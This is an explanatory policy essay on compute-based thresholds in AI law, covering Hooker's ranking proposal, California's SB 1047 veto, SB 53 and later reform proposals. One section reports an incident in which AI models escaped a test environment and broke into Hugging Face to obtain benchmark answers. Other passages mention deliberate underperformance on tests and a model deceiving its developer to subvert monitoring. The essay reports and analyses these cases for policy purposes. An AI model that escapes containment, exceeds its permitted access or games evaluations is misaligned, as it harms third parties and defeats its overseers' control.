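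These discounts replace a count of the FLOP used in a training run with an estimate of how much compute the developer would have needed without distillation or inference techniques. Heim and Koessler call a closely related measure effective compute and advise regulators not to use it yet, because researchers don't agree on which performance test to base it on and outsiders would struggle to verify the result. The discounts would make compute a better proxy for capability, but it would lose the simplicity that made it attractive to lawmakers.

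The count also applies to one model at a time, but many products combine several. Two models trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP each might check each other's work and perform better together than either alone. Each stays below the threshold unless their developer merges the weights.

In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that a developer could split a training run between data centres so that no single one carries out all of it. This wouldn't change the legal count, but it would make a false report harder to detect. Ball doubts the most extreme version, in which people train models on huge numbers of scattered personal devices.

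### Ranking models instead

Hooker would replace the fixed number with a threshold that moves automatically. Each year, regulators would focus on the top 5–10% of models, ranked on an index of several measures. The index could include compute, tests for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and a general measure of answer quality. Governments could change the index as their concerns changed.

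Hooker argues that a fixed threshold works well for something like birth weight, which follows a bell curve that barely changes from year to year. The distribution of training compute is heavily skewed and changes fast, so a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. Hooker also suggests comparing models within classes, such as general-purpose and biological models, because they need different amounts of compute. This would stop large language models from crowding every biological model out of the ranking, but developers might try to choose whichever class suits them, as they could under the US order.

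Hooker cites as precedents the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60% of median income, and a US consumer credit limit that rises with a price index. Neither works like a percentile. A country could have nobody below 60% of its median income, but there will always be a top 10% of models, even if none of them is dangerous.

If developers release 200 models in a year, a rule that covers the top 5–10% would have regulators examine 10 to 20 of them. If developers also release 400 minor variants, such as fine-tuned copies, the rule would cover 30 to 60 models. If all the variants score badly, a 10% cutoff would cover the top 60 original models instead of the top 20, though the other 40 have not changed.

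If the variants are close copies of the best models, the effect is the reverse. If each of the ten best models had 40 variants with almost identical scores, the best model, its variants and part of the second model's family would fill the top 60 places, and the other eight leading models would be left out.

A percentile threshold fixes the share of models scrutinized each year, but not the number, which Hooker expects it to guarantee. The number depends on what counts as a separate model. Pistillo and Villalobos found more than a million models on the sharing site Hugging Face at the end of 2024. If each counted separately, the top 5% would include more than 50,000 models. A regulator could avoid this by grouping variants with the model they came from and examining a fixed number, such as the top 20.

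The timing is harder to fix, because a developer can't know a model's rank before training it. The index requires test results from a finished model, and the rank depends on everyone else's results. The developer of a model released in February might learn the following January that it should have had extra scrutiny. Regulators could publish a cut-off based on the previous year's scores, but developers would still need a finished model to know whether they had exceeded it. To find the top 20, someone would also have to test all 200 models, including those from small companies that a compute threshold would have exempted.

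Heim and Koessler describe a moving threshold that is easier to plan for, set at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model so far. If that model had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. But this threshold would rise as training runs grow, even when better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so they would let regulators override any automatic rule. If the threshold is fixed, they want it reviewed at least every couple of months, far more often than a legislature could manage. Review clauses have since appeared in US state laws too.

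They also object to selecting models by test results because, besides the delay, a developer could choose favourable tests or make a model underperform on purpose. They do suggest combining compute with the number of users, which would help find widely used models whose failures could affect many people.

The EU's system already has some of the flexibility that Hooker wanted. The 10^25 threshold is fixed, but the underlying legal test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and the European Commission expects that level to rise over time. A provider above the threshold can use test results to argue that its model has fallen behind the frontier, though its duties continue while the Commission decides. For models below the threshold, the Commission can consider a list of criteria that resembles Hooker's index, including capabilities, training data and number of users. However, it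 has to apply that list model by model, without an annual ranking to help it choose which models to examine.

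## How have lawmakers and developers drawn the line since 2024?

### SB 1047 and its veto

In August 2024, a month after Hooker's essay appeared, the California legislature passed SB 1047, which attached much heavier duties to the 10^26 threshold than the US order did and added a cost test. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

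The cost test made the effective threshold depend on the price of computing. Suppose a chip performs 989 trillion operations a second at its peak, runs at half that speed and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 56 million chip-hours and cost $112 million, so the bill would apply. If the rent fell to $1 an hour, the same run would cost $56 million, and a developer could use almost 1.8 × 10^26 operations before reaching the bill's $100 million threshold. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figures, but the dollar amounts would only have risen with inflation, so the agency could not have extended the law to a model that cost less than those amounts to train, however capable it was.

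Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and have a way to shut it down completely. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. From 2026, developers would also have needed an independent audit every year.

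Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

This is close to Hooker's argument, but the veto message doesn't mention her or cite any research. Transformer wrote that Newsom was following "the lead of certain academics", which doesn't establish that the essay influenced the veto. Hooker had evidence that small models were catching up with larger ones in general ability, whereas Newsom predicted that small models might become as dangerous as the largest.

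Newsom's other main objection was that the bill ignored how people would use a model. He said it applied strict standards to a large model even when it performed basic functions, but did not consider whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that if developers build such systems unsafely, no one can enforce restrictions on what people then do with them.

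The argument that small models can be as dangerous as large ones was a weak reason to veto the bill. If that is true, a legislature could add a capability test and cover both. The veto instead left models of every size without the bill's safeguards.

### Advice from the California report

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to lead a study of what California should do instead. The study was published in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised that thresholds such as training compute "should not be used alone". They wrote that compute thresholds, if used at all, may work best as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply.

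Hooker's influence on this report is documented, since it cites her essay for the claim that compute is a limited proxy for risk and for the advice to use compute as an initial filter. It also cites Heim and Koessler for that advice, although they are the main defenders of compute thresholds and Hooker is the best-known critic.

The report compares four kinds of threshold:

| Threshold based on | Example | Main difficulties |
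|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees or revenue | Small companies can build influential models, and big companies in other industries may only be experimenting with AI |
| Cost | Training compute | Better algorithms make the number outdated, and it leaves out how people use the model |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Results come only after training, and experts disagree about which tests to trust |
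| Impact | Number of commercial users | The number is known only after release, and developers of open models may never know it |

The paper recommends starting from the purpose of the law. A government that wants to prevent misuse might select models by their dangerous abilities, while one that wants to protect startups might exempt companies with low revenue. The government should then consider three things about the quantity it uses to set the threshold: how early a developer can know whether the law applies, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on all three, which helps explain why lawmakers kept using it despite its faults as a measure of risk.

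The group had published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. Some respondents called compute thresholds useful and necessary, and others wanted the group to reject them more strongly, but everyone who discussed them acknowledged significant flaws. In the final version, the group strengthened its criticism of relying on compute alone. It also advised lawmakers to allow for replacing the metric as well as updating the threshold.

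### SB 53's two tests

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the same threshold as in the revoked US order. It divides developers of these models into two groups by revenue.

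| Developer's annual revenue, including affiliates | With a model above 10^26 operations | With only smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| More than $500 million | Basic duties, plus a published safety framework and assessments of catastrophic risk | No duties as a frontier developer |
| $500 million or less | Basic duties: a short public report on each new frontier model, and reports of serious incidents | No duties as a frontier developer |

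SB 53's revenue test can reduce a developer's duties, but it never extends the law to a model below the compute threshold. A company with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under the law for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. The California report had warned against ordinary company-size thresholds because small companies can build influential models, but it accepted a revenue test as a way to protect startups, which is how SB 53 uses it. Adding the test to the compute threshold therefore doesn't address Newsom's objection to SB 1047, because the test only narrows the law.

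The legislature acknowledged this gap in its findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be needed.

The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations in the original run and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. This is better than counting only the original run, now that developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. The definition doesn't mention the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the European Commission's guidelines count when the data is private.

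SB 53 also has a gap when two companies train the same model. A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. This spares a company that makes a small adjustment to someone else's frontier model. But if one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with the same amount, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold, yet on a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer.

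Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure shows how much SB 53 can miss. If most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 operations even with later training included, the law didn't require Anthropic to publish a report on them. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy, but the law can't generate much evidence about models it doesn't cover.

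SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider how early a developer can know that the law applies, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria closely match the three practical considerations in the California report. They also favour compute over capability tests, which require a finished model, so the department would need a strong reason to recommend abandoning a compute threshold.

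The department can only make recommendations, and the legislature would have to change the law. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly.

New York and Illinois have since passed broadly similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and Singer and colleagues say SB 53 inspired the other two. Both states were considering their own bills before California acted. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues described those bills as combining published safety protocols with annual outside audits, which SB 53 doesn't require.

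### The Hugging Face break-in

The first major test of SB 53 came in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models and data. According to a California Assembly hearing paper, they were trying to get the answers to the benchmark they were taking. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

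According to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, the state's review of its AI laws, published in November, attributed this to the reliance on a threshold of 10^26 operations. That is plausible, because a developer only has to report incidents involving its frontier models. If OpenAI trained the models with less compute than that, it did not have to report what they did.

But the law also has a narrow definition of a "critical safety incident", and this was a separate obstacle. It includes four kinds of event:

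- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, with "catastrophic" meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

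Breaking into a website doesn't meet any of the first three conditions unless someone is hurt or the damage is enormous. The fourth is closer to what happened, since the models got out of an environment meant to contain them. But to meet it, the models would also have had to deceive OpenAI, and their behaviour would have had to show a greater risk of catastrophe. The law also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, though that exclusion might not cover a test of some other ability.

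So lowering the compute threshold would probably not have been enough to make this incident reportable. McCandlish may be right about the first obstacle, but a model trained with 10^27 operations could have done the same thing and still fallen outside the definition. In the dispute over Hooker's essay, the case is therefore better evidence that California set its reporting standard too high than that compute is a poor proxy for risk.

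Pho reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have chosen the earlier one, SB 1047. That bill defined an incident more broadly, including a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, provided that the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. However, SB 1047's compute threshold in 2026 would still have been 10^26 operations, together with the $100 million cost test. If SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face incident because of the compute threshold, SB 1047 wouldn't have covered it either.

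Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the bill, asked the state in August to strengthen it. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The resulting review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out two months later. One of its four outside advisers was Alondra Nelson, the first author of a 2024 comment that the California report had quoted in arguing against using any single threshold.

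The California governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists three main proposals. California would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It would expand incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

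The announcement goes much further than lowering the compute threshold. Its standards for "all AI companies" would apply the most basic duties regardless of compute, which would address Newsom's 2024 concern about smaller models. But if the testing requirement also applied to every company, startups would face the costs that Transformer warned about. The announcement also mentions independent oversight of "powerful AI models". If the legislature reserves some duties for those models, it will still have to define "powerful", and none of the three proposals includes a compute threshold or a replacement for one.

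Legislators may have to decide soon. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Department of Technology's first recommendations on SB 53's definitions are due at the start of that month.

### Should the threshold be 10^25?

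Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a less drastic change, which would cover large developers' models trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same threshold the EU uses. David Sacks, the investor President Trump chose in 2024 as his AI adviser, objects that this would burden smaller companies. He estimates that the leading models use about 10^27 operations, about 100 times Anthropic's proposed threshold.

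The objection about cost would be serious if the threshold applied to everyone. On the same chips, rented at $2 an hour as before, a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $11 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. But Anthropic's proposal concerns large developers. If "large" meant what it does in SB 53, a company with revenue of $500 million or less would be exempt from the new duties, however much compute it used. Sacks's objection would then apply mainly to companies that have more than $500 million in revenue but are small compared with Anthropic or OpenAI.

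Sacks's estimate for the leading models is compatible with Anthropic's disclosure, which concerned only most of its own models, but the two figures support different thresholds. Heim and Koessler describe a moving threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's compute. If the largest model used 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26, which is already California's threshold. That rule would still miss the Claude models that advanced the frontier with less compute. A threshold at Anthropic's figure would cover more of them, but also many models well behind the frontier.

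In June, Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who have both worked at OpenAI, had argued about the more basic question of whether standards should be based on FLOP. Achiam criticised such standards, while Shavit defended them as a protection for smaller models. Under a compute threshold, the developer of a small model knows before training begins that the extra duties won't apply, an assurance that a test based on abilities can't offer.

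Sacks and Shavit both worry about the burden on smaller developers, but a lower threshold protects fewer of them. Limiting the duties to companies with high revenue would restore much of that protection, but it would also exempt a low-revenue company that trained a frontier model. The California report had already cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer of influential and potentially risky models.
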